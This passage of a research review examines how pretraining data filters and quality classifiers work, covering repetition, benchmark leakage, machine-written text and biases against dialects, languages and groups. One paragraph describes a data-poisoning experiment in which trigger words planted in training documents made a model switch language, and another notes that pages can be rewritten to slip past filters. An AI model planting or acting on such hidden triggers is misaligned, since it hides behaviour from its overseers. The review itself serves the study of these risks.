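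Some separate evidence suggests that the benefit of a classifier shrinks as models grow. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters improved a 1.5-billion-weight model by 1.4 and 2.0 points over raw FineWeb, but improved a 7-billion-weight model that uses only part of its network at a time by 0.5 and 1.5. This is only a hint, because it compares just two models and they differ in design as well as size.

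### How much repetition is too much?

Developers often limit training to four passes over the data, based on a 2023 study in which Muennighoff and colleagues repeated an entire data set. The limit is higher when only the most valuable text is repeated. In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues mixed a small amount of valuable text with a large supply of ordinary text. The best number of passes over the valuable text reached 15 to 20, because the model was still seeing new material in the ordinary text.

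They also tested whether it is better to repeat a small, excellent set or use a larger set of lower quality. They ranked documents with DCLM's classifier and mixed the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% with unfiltered DCLM text. The top 5% was best until about 5 billion training tokens, and then the top 10% overtook it. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. The top 1% did worse even though the test text was the data used to train the classifier, which should have favoured the stricter filter.

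Larger models may tolerate fewer repeats of the same data. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained on a mixture in which 80% of the tokens came from a small specialised collection. With scientific and mathematical text, 16 passes beat 8 for a model with 50 million weights, but 8 passes were better at 80 million. At 520 million, 8 passes beat 16 in all twelve paired runs, by about 0.5 in loss, and used half as many tokens. Four passes were worse than eight.

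This doesn't hold for every way of scaling up. Wang and Kanamori cite another 2026 study in which the best number of passes rose slightly with model size when the number of training tokens per weight stayed fixed. The kind of text also matters. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, and found that text on subjects that models predict well can generally be repeated more.

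There is no standard retention rate for developers to look up, but small runs can help them predict the right one. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula that predicts loss from text quality, repetition and model size. On new mixtures and larger runs, up to 7 billion weights and 425 billion tokens, its predictions were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at most.

### Can the best filter be no filter?

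Mohri and colleagues drew 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on each dataset for as long as more training helped. The smallest model, with 15 million weights, always did better with rule-based filtering than without it. Models with 330 million weights or more eventually did better on the raw crawl than on any filtered version, including the one made with DCLM's filter. The researchers measured average loss on three collections of text cleaner than the crawl, so the raw crawl's advantage didn't come merely from resembling the test data.

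The small pool makes this a hard test for strict filters. DCLM's filter keeps 2.1% of the tokens, or about 14 million, which a large model can nearly memorise. With larger pools, the raw crawl needed more passes to overtake filtered data. A 1-billion-weight model trained on the raw crawl beat one trained on data filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion.

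From these crossing points, the researchers estimate that raw text would beat RefinedWeb's rules on the full 240-trillion-token pool at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pretraining runs, which they put near 5 × 10²⁶. Two ways of extrapolating gave similar answers, but both start from pools of at most 10 billion tokens and extend the trend by a factor of 24,000, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The estimate still supports the view that filtering saves compute rather than protecting a model from harm, and compute will be scarce for a good while.

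To see how bad text could get, the researchers added random strings of letters to the pool, as well as other web pages with their words shuffled. The junk made small models worse. But a 330-million-weight model trained for long enough did better with the shuffled pages than without them, unless they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. At that ratio, the model had not caught up by the end of the test. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can learn something from it.

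False statements in normal prose should be more harmful, because nothing marks them as junk. To see how common they are, Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for pages related to test questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The check covered only four subjects, all from academic tests, so it provides little evidence about topics where false claims are popular. The pool also predates 2023, so it contains few pages written by AI.

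### Toxic text that made a model easier to control

Discarded text can also have value that doesn't appear until after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-weight models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the forum posts didn't displace any clean text. Then they tried several ways to make the models less toxic.

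One of these was steering, which finds directions in a model's internal activations that separate toxic from harmless text and pushes the activations toward the harmless side as the model writes. Another was DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for one of two sets of prompts, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets.

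| Treatment | Clean data | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

The forum posts made the untreated model more toxic, but they also made every treatment work better. Weak steering is the most useful case because it cut toxicity by two thirds and barely raised the loss. Strong steering damaged the model's general ability to predict text much more. When more than 10% of the data came from 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again.

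The researchers argue that a model trained on few toxic examples mixes up toxicity with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. In support, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations identified toxic text more accurately when the training data had included 4chan. However, the models were small, and toxicity was graded by Perspective, an automatic scorer. The benefit also depends on someone applying the treatment. A developer who published the untreated weights would release a more toxic model than one trained on clean data.

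## What does a trained quality classifier measure?

A quality classifier's score depends on how much a document resembles the examples that someone chose or graded as good. Those examples also have particular subjects, lengths and styles, which the classifier can learn along with quality.

### Choosing examples or grading pages

Developers train these classifiers in two main ways. In the first, they choose a set of good documents, such as encyclopedia articles or answers to questions. Nait Saada and colleagues, a team at Apple and Oxford, follow a typical recipe:

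1. Convert every document into an embedding of 384 numbers.
2. Train a logistic regression (a linear formula whose output is squeezed between 0 and 1) to tell good documents from the same number of random web documents.
3. Score the pool and keep the top fraction.

The training set can be small. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a large filtered web collection, uses 400,000 documents, half of them good examples.

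The second way is to have a large language model grade a sample of web pages, then train a small classifier to predict the grades. The best-known example is the FineWeb-Edu classifier, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues). The language model is prompted to give each page up to five points for how useful it would be in teaching school pupils. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic and its third if it is coherent and introduces key ideas from the curriculum. The usual filter keeps pages that score at least 3.

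The small classifier makes it practical to score a whole crawl. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, used a 70-billion-weight model to grade 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. Its small classifier then scored 6.5 billion documents in about 2,800 GPU-hours, reading at most 512 tokens of each. The classifier matched the large model's grades fairly well but not perfectly. Of the test documents that the large model had graded low, it graded 63% low and 5% high.

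### A ratio of two probabilities

For a classifier trained on chosen examples, we can work out what a perfect one would measure. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of document x in the good (high-quality) set, and p_LQ(x) its probability in the ordinary web pool. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and learns perfectly, its score s depends only on the ratio r of the two:

$$s=\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad\text{where}\quad r=p_{\text{HQ}}(x)\,/\,p_{\text{LQ}}(x).$$

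The score rises with the ratio r, so a document ranks highly if it is much more common in the good set than on the web. Here are two invented documents:

| Document | Probability in the good set | Probability in the pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening guide | 4 in a million | 8 in a million | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Worked physics solution | 1 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 10 | 0.91 |

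The gardening guide is four times as probable in the good set, but it ranks lower because gardening guides are common on the web. A filter that keeps only documents scoring above 0.5 drops it.

Importance sampling keeps each document with a probability proportional to the same ratio r, so the selection has the same make-up as the good set. In the example, it would select four gardening guides for every physics solution (8 × 0.5 against 0.1 × 10). The classifier filter keeps the documents whose ratio is above a cut-off, so even a perfect classifier doesn't reproduce that make-up.

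The ratio is also affected by differences unrelated to quality. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from language models, as one of their good sets. Its documents are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples didn't fix this. The bias went away only when the researchers matched the lengths of the ordinary web examples to those of the OpenOrca examples. They call the bias undesired, but a perfect classifier would have it too, because length helps to separate the two sets.

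### Better test results, worse predictions of the good set

Nait Saada and colleagues tested what this kind of filter does to a model. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, with several different good sets, and trained models with 350 million weights on the results. They always kept enough text to avoid repetition. As the filters became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose. The exception was a filter based on mathematical web pages, which did worse at its strictest setting. (The best share to keep showed no clear trend with compute, unlike in Mizrahi and colleagues' experiments.)

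The loss on the good set, by contrast, fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter, for every good set except the ARC-Easy questions. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile (a collection of specialist web text) as the good set, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

If a model learned its filtered training data perfectly, its loss on the good set would be

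$$H(D_{\text{HQ}})+\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{HQ}}\,\Vert\,D_{\text{filtered}}).$$

The first term is the good set's unpredictability, which no filter changes. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the filtered data represents the good set. So a rising loss suggests that the stricter filter is moving the data away from the good set. In the earlier example, a model trained without gardening guides would do badly on the ones in the good set.

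To check this explanation, the researchers split KnowledgePile into tenths by classifier score. As the filter tightened, the loss on the top tenth fell steadily, while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The top tenth was also closer to the test. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-weight model on it improved ARC-Easy accuracy, but fine-tuning on the same amount of text from all of KnowledgePile did not.

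The classifier's failure to copy the good set can therefore be an advantage. With OpenOrca as the target, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but lower test accuracy. With ARC-Easy itself as the target, importance sampling did well on both loss and accuracy. Copying the good set closely makes sense only if the developer wants the model to be good at that set itself.

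The paper's most surprising claim is that filtered web text can be better training data than the good set, even when the good set is large. OpenOrca is too small to test this, so the researchers built a larger good set from the top 20% of RedPajama, as ranked by an OpenOrca classifier. They used this set to train a second classifier and kept the top 1%. The model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for the one trained on the larger good set.

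But this "good set" was already filtered web text, so the experiment compares a strict filter with a looser one. We can't conclude from it that filtered web pages would beat an equally large set of textbooks.

The result also does not fit well with the paper's title, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, or its advice to use classifiers mainly for discarding bad text. If the benefit came only from removing junk, tightening the filter from 20% to 1% should have added little. The strictest filters probably also move the data toward the subjects and style of the tests. A developer who only wants to remove junk can set a looser threshold. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, drops pages that fall below the threshold on any of these, and still keeps 23.2 billion of 34.2 billion documents.

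### Does a higher score mean cleaner data?

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stronger test of quality, which they call data-conditioning. One data set is better conditioned than another if a model trained on the first predicts the *second* at least as well as a model trained on the second does. For the same amount of training,

$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}},\,D_{\text{dirty}})\;\le\;L(\theta_{\text{dirty}},\,D_{\text{dirty}}).$$

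A model may learn more about messy text from a cleaner version of it than from the messy text itself, because real training is imperfect and noise slows it down. If training were perfect, no other data could prepare a model for a kind of text better than text of that kind.

The researchers first tried this on an artificial quality scale, which they made by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on mixtures with fewer shuffled documents usually predicted the messier mixtures better than models trained on the messier mixtures themselves. The exception was models trained on no shuffled documents, presumably because they never learn to predict shuffled text. The pattern changed little between models with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, so developers could run the test on small models.

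Then they replaced the shuffled mixtures with web text grouped into bands by its score from an OpenOrca classifier, and the pattern disappeared. Training on the middle bands gave a lower loss on the bottom 30% than training on the bottom 30% did, as we would expect if the score measured cleanliness. But it also gave a lower loss on the top 5% than training on the top 5% did. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more varied.

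The classifier's scores probably fail because the bands differ in subject and style. Shuffled and unshuffled pages cover the same subjects, so a model can learn about one from the other. A page of exam answers teaches a model much less about how people write in a gardening forum.

This result rules out treating the score as a simple scale from dirty to clean, where a higher score is always better. It isn't a strong argument against using the filter, because developers rarely need a model that predicts low-scoring web pages well, and a collection of excellent physics textbooks might fail the same test.

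### Making a page look educational

If style affects the score, someone can raise a page's score without adding any information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random FineWeb documents. They told a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite each document in the style of Wikipedia without adding or dropping facts, and to stay within 10% of the original length. Three educational classifiers then scored both versions.

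| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewrites that reach 3 after scoring 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. A customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went from a score of 0.52 to 2.76, just short of the usual threshold, when it was rewritten as an article headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea". The score of a lesson plan on binary code, already 4.17, barely changed. In a second test with FineWeb-Edu, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas.

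Part of the problem may come from the language model that graded the training pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to grade 100 documents with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. However, the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Some of the increase may well be deserved. The grading prompt explicitly rewards coherent, well-organised writing, and a rewrite can make a muddled page easier to learn from. Other researchers rewrite web text in this style to get better training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train models on the rewritten pages, so we don't know how many of the newly accepted ones would have been useful. They also tried only one style, so the classifiers may be responding to Wikipedia's style in particular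 or to any tidy prose from a language model.

The tea review is harder to defend. Anyone who wants their content in a training set, such as an advertiser or propagandist, could rewrite thousands of pages the same way without seeing the classifier or knowing how it works. Each page that passes the filter also makes up a larger share of the filtered data than it did of the pool. If the filter keeps a tenth of the text, that share is ten times as large.

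A small amount of text can change a model's behavior. Godey and colleagues added 25,600 documents to their training data in which three Latin words came just before a switch from English to French, and another 25,600 for German. Each document appeared once among trillions of tokens. The version with 8 billion weights switched language in over 98% of tests when the trigger words appeared. They put these documents straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many an attacker could get past a filter.

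### Do classifiers let more benchmark questions through?

Many test questions are on the web, where a crawler can collect them along with the answers. If a classifier favours text written like an exam, these questions may become more common in the filtered data. A model could then score well by remembering the answers.

Godey and colleagues tested this by adding 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, to 99,965 ordinary web documents. Fifteen came from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (difficult science questions). The team then ranked all the documents with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%, so a filter that keeps the top 5% would make these questions about 20 times as common in the filtered data.

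FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, trained on grades for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, didn't seem to raise their rank much. The likely reason is format, since both DCLM's good examples and benchmarks are mostly short questions with direct answers.

They also searched the training data of two generations of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. About 1% of MMLU questions appeared word for word in the data for OLMo-1, compared with 24% for OLMo-2, which used text filtered by DCLM's classifier. This is only loose evidence about the filter, because the two data sets differ in other ways. They also searched only for the question, and some questions are as generic as "Which of the following statements is true?".

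It is also unclear how much these matches helped. OLMo-2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matched MMLU questions than on the rest, but the gap was also 6.2 points for one of Godey and colleagues' own models and 6.4 points for EuroLLM 9B, which comes from a different developer. The matched questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into all three models' training data.

The strongest reply comes from experiments that removed the leaked questions and trained again. DCLM (Li et al.) searched its filtered data for pages containing an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. The new model scored 52.7 on MMLU and 78.4 on HellaSwag, no lower than before.

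*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) used a different classifier and found that removing every passage that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark slightly lowered the English results overall. The filtered data still gave better results after this removal than FineWeb did with its overlaps left in. On MMLU, both models trained on filtered data scored at least 32.2%, and neither FineWeb model scored above 30.5%.

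So leaked questions don't appear to explain most of the improvement from these filters. But the searches can miss reworded questions, and they can't show whether a model gained from seeing so many other questions and answers in the same format.

Developers can reduce the risk by removing benchmark text before they filter. *FLUX* (2026) describes a search of about 62 million documents, which found 243 that overlapped with nine benchmarks. Even if a filter kept only 5% of the pool, including all 243 of these documents, they would make up less than 0.01% of the selected documents.

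Some recent models have a much bigger leakage problem than this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models (models before instruction tuning) keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions and answers from the same test, and in total it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Without credit for the leaked questions, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first of the four models to last.

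The study didn't examine filters, and a classifier probably isn't the main cause of leakage on that scale. ERNIE often wrote out the questions in the order of the test file, which suggests that whole test sets were in its training data.

### Do they favour machine-written text?

Trained quality classifiers probably favor text that resembles a language model's output. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the good examples for DCLM's classifier include OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. One of the two classifiers in *GneissWeb* was also trained partly on synthetic text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on a language model's grades, so it may favor the kind of prose that model rated highly.

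Rewriting experiments support this suspicion. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a learned quality rater called DataMan gave the original web documents an average score of 3.28. Versions rephrased by a language model averaged 4.10, or 4.26 after extra training of that model. The Wikipedia-style rewrites, which were all machine-written, also got higher scores. But in both cases the model was tidying up an existing page, and a spam page that a model writes from scratch may score much lower.

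In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine writing more directly. They collected human YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, had language models write comments on the same videos, and joined comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens. Educational scores were similar for both. A separate quality classifier put most machine-written documents in its middle grade, while the human ones were more spread out across the grades. The human documents and the most varied machine-written ones were the most likely to survive filtering.

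This is evidence against the idea that the classifier scores every kind of machine text higher, but YouTube comments are a weak test of an educational classifier. Almost all of them score near the bottom, whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a difference would be hard to detect.

Evidence from the web itself is indirect. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the share of FineWeb's text scoring at least 3 for educational value rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. The rise could come from more machine-written pages or from a change in which sites the crawler was able to visit.

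Machine-written pages are also unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI-written or AI-edited text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites in August 2026, but on 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones. It was also less common on .edu and .gov sites than on .com sites. An educational classifier might therefore favour the style of machine-written pages and still remove many of them because of their subject.

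Even a moderate bias for or against AI-generated text would have a large effect on the filtered data. About 24% of all pages contain such text. If a filter kept 20% of these pages and 10% of the others, they would make up 39% of the filtered data. If it kept 5% of them and still kept 10% of the others, their share would fall to 14%. Researchers could roughly estimate the bias by running AI detectors on the same crawl before and after filtering, provided they corrected for the detectors' errors.

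A preference for machine-written text wouldn't necessarily make the data worse. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, the rewritten documents had higher influence scores than the originals, because the model had already seen the originals many times and could learn little more from them. The greater risk is a loss of variety. Tripto and colleagues found that human comments varied more than machine-written ones in meaning, wording and tone, and that variety fell faster among the machine-written comments as the number of comments grew. A quality classifier can miss this kind of repetition, as can any filter that scores samples one at a time.

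## Whose writing and images do learned filters remove?

A filter can raise the average benchmark score and still remove most of what one group of people has written or photographed. Researchers audit filters for this by sorting the samples in a pool into groups and comparing the share of each group that the filter keeps. Sorting is the hard part, because a crawl rarely records who wrote a page or who appears in a photograph. Most published audits cover filters from 2023 or earlier. Only one audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover text collections built with current quality classifiers, and it covers a single dialect.

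### Images and captions

Hong and colleagues audited the CLIP score on DataComp's small pool of 12.8 million pairs, keeping the top 30%. To assign groups, they searched captions for identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim", detected each caption's language, looked up the website's country, and ran software that guesses gender and age from faces.

The filter kept pairs with English captions much more often than others. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample of the pool, and the filter kept 48% of them, compared with 30% of all pairs. It must therefore have kept only about 20% of the rest, raising the English share to roughly 57% of the filtered data. Websites from non-Western countries also lost more pairs than Western ones. Among pairs with English captions, that gap was smaller and didn't always appear, so much of it probably comes from language.

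The face software detected exactly one face each in about 11,000 of 100,000 images. It labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. A second method compared CLIP's embedding of each face with photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race. By that method, the filter kept 28% of the male images and 25% of the female ones. The two methods give different estimates of the pool's original imbalance, but by both, filtering appears to have made it worse.

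Hong and colleagues call this pattern, in which groups already scarce in the pool become scarcer, exclusion amplification. It doesn't hold for every group. When they sorted faces by race, the share of images the filter kept was, from lowest to highest, in the Asian, White, Latino and Black groups, although the White group made up two thirds of the images.

The audit also can't show whether the CLIP score would differ between two pairs that are identical except for who is pictured. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest retention rate of any type of website, probably because their captions describe the pictures carefully. Images of a group that often appears in stock photographs would therefore be kept more often even if the score didn't depend on who was pictured.

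### What English-only captions cost

Measuring how much such losses matter requires training models with and without the missing data. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did this in *No Filter* with SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP. Some models were trained only on pairs with English captions, and others on pairs from all languages, with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs, and each set-up was run with three random seeds.

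| Test | English captions only | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world (GLDv2) | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for an image (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% |

All five differences are statistically significant. In one example, the English-only model mistook Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. But a developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO, two of the most popular tests, would conclude that dropping the other languages had improved the model.

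Dollar Street also records household income. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects from the richest homes and 29.9% from the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on all languages narrowed the gap to 27.4 points, so the English-only rule explains only a small part of it.

An English-only rule is cruder than a CLIP score, but filtering by CLIP score has a similar, weaker effect because it makes English dominant. Pouget and colleagues' main findings still held when they removed about 60% of both data sets with a quality filter trained on global data.

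### Word lists, dialects and a current classifier

The best-known audit of text filtering examined a hand-written rule. C4 excludes every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, most of them sexual or offensive. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets, their locations and US census data. The word list removed 42% of pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English.

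Some of these pages were pornography, which the rule was supposed to catch. But when Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law or politics. In a small sample of removed pages containing the word "gay", 36% were neither sexual nor offensive.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same dialect model on newer collections, including some built with the quality classifiers discussed earlier. The table shows five of the paper's twelve collections.

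| Collection | Filtering | Pages labelled African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 | Little | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Rules | 0.12% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules and a fastText classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Rules and an educational classifier | 0.0009% |

The last row matters most because the educational classifier selected FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb. The share of these pages fell about thirtyfold, which suggests that the classifier kept them at about a thirtieth of its average rate. The estimate is rough because Deas and colleagues examined only a sample of FineWeb. They also tested 16 filters separately and found that most were more likely to keep the English typical of white Americans, especially in text from social media or song lyrics. FineWeb-Edu is still used to train models, including the one described in *EngGPT2* (2026).

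However, these dialect labels are unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of the dialect with training in linguistics to check pages from C4. The speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages that the model gave a 50–60% chance of being in it, but in only 23.0% of the pages that the model gave a chance above 90%. Many of the mislabeled pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

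Some of the "African American English" that filters remove is spam, and both the 42% and the thirtyfold drop depend on these labels. If filters catch spam more readily than real writing, these figures overstate the loss of real dialect. I still expect an educational filter to remove most of the real dialect, because everyday conversation and song lyrics don't fit a school curriculum well.

Keeping more of these pages might not represent the speakers well either. The annotators judged over a quarter of the dialect texts from C4 unsuitable for a language model to produce, though they often disagreed about which ones. Some of the texts came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

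### When the good examples come from a few kinds of writer

If a group rarely writes for the sources that supply a quality classifier's good examples, the classifier will tend to give that group's pages low scores, however well written they are.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter's examples of high-quality text came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had shared. In the public copy of the Reddit collection, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest sources were British and American news organisations.

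The researchers scored 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers and matched the schools to census data. These articles suit the test because they all belong to one genre and few are likely to be spam. With the other measured factors held equal, a school in a fully rural county scored 6.9 points lower (out of 100) than one in a fully urban county. Doubling local home values added about 1 point. The measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

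An article's subject mattered much more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The comparison between schools didn't adjust for subject, so part of the rural gap may reflect what the students wrote about.

The filter's scores were also only weakly related to some other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and unreliable. For essays from an English exam, the scores varied far more with the essay question than with the examiner's mark.

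In a larger audit, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owners' descriptions of their occupations, interests and locations from those pages. It then ran ten filters on another page from each site. When the GPT-3 style classifier removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages. When it kept only the top 10%, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages.

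A classifier whose good examples came only from Wikipedia favoured sopranos, conductors and composers instead. This difference supports the idea that these filters select partly by subject, and so favour some occupations over others.

Filters don't consistently favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations' pages to score higher than individuals' because organisations can afford editors, but nearly every filter scored individuals' pages higher. They also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the effect was small.

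Current filters also favor some genres over others. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, describes DCLM's data as more varied and conversational than FineWeb-Edu. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school and science questions, while those trained on DCLM did better on common-sense tests. On most of these tests, a model trained on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM scored nearly as well as the better of the two. Combining filters that use different examples of good text can therefore reduce a skew toward one genre, though nobody checked whether it also restored any particular group's writing.

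### English that software takes for another language

Most pipelines for English models identify a page's language before judging its quality. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that this step removed about half of all documents because they weren't in English. The cut-offs vary widely. FineWeb requires a fastText score of at least 0.65 for English, according to *GneissWeb*, while C4 requires 0.99 from a different program.

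Lucy and colleagues tested four language identifiers on their self-described websites. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject explains part of the difference, because 29.2% of the East Asian sites belonged to a group about equipment and product quality. Pages in that group often contain little but names and specifications, and they score badly wherever they come from. But after the researchers adjusted for subject and length, pages from Asia still scored lowest with all four identifiers.

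They found two explanations. The software often misclassified English text that contained the names of foreign people, places or products. Other pages were in two languages, such as English and Chinese, and scoring each page as a whole lowered their score for English. Scoring each paragraph separately would save the English parts of these pages, but it wouldn't help with text misclassified because of foreign names.

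The audit probably understates the problem. It included only pages with a fastText score above 0.5, so it missed pages that fastText had wrongly scored lower. The country labels, with an estimated accuracy of 91%, are more reliable than the dialect labels.

### A scoring model that is weak on some languages

OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so a Japanese caption can get a low CLIP score even if it describes the picture perfectly. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) tested this by translating every caption in DataComp's medium pool into English and filtering again. The scores came from a CLIP-style network designed for filtering, which filtered better than OpenAI's CLIP.

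Before translation, pairs with English captions made up about a third of the pool but most of the top-scoring pairs. After translation, most of the top-scoring pairs had captions originally written in other languages. The images hadn't changed, so the original ranking must have depended heavily on language. The table shows how well the resulting models performed. GeoDE tests common objects photographed in six regions, and the score given is for the region where each model did worst.

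| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average, 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0M | 0.283 | 0.666 | 0.327 |
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6M | 0.316 | 0.688 | 0.350 |
| Same pairs, translated after filtering | 25.6M | 0.304 | 0.668 | 0.331 |
| Translated first, then filtered | 25.6M | 0.329 | 0.709 | 0.359 |
| Second and fourth sets combined | 51.2M | 0.336 | 0.725 | 0.361 |

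Translating the captions after filtering made the model worse, so the improvement in the fourth row must come from choosing different pairs. Among filters that kept 30% of the pool, translating before filtering improved GeoDE accuracy in every region, with the largest gain, 5.5 points, in Africa.

ImageNet accuracy also rose, which is surprising because Pouget and colleagues found that translated data from all languages lowered it. The supply of English data may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' pool of 128 million pairs contained a limited number of good English ones, and their best English-only set had 16 million. Pouget and colleagues drew on a much larger collection, where good English pairs were probably easier to find.

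### One threshold for the whole pool

A strict filter can turn a small difference in average scores into a large gap in retention. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. The table shows how retention changes as a shared threshold rises.

| Kept from the higher-scoring group | Kept from the lower-scoring group | Ratio |
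|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 0.24 |

A difference in scores between groups could come from skewed examples, a weak scoring model, or a real difference in how much junk each group contains. The threshold then determines how much that difference affects what is removed from each group. Many current text filters keep about 10% of documents or fewer, so audits of looser filters may understate the gaps that these stricter filters would produce.

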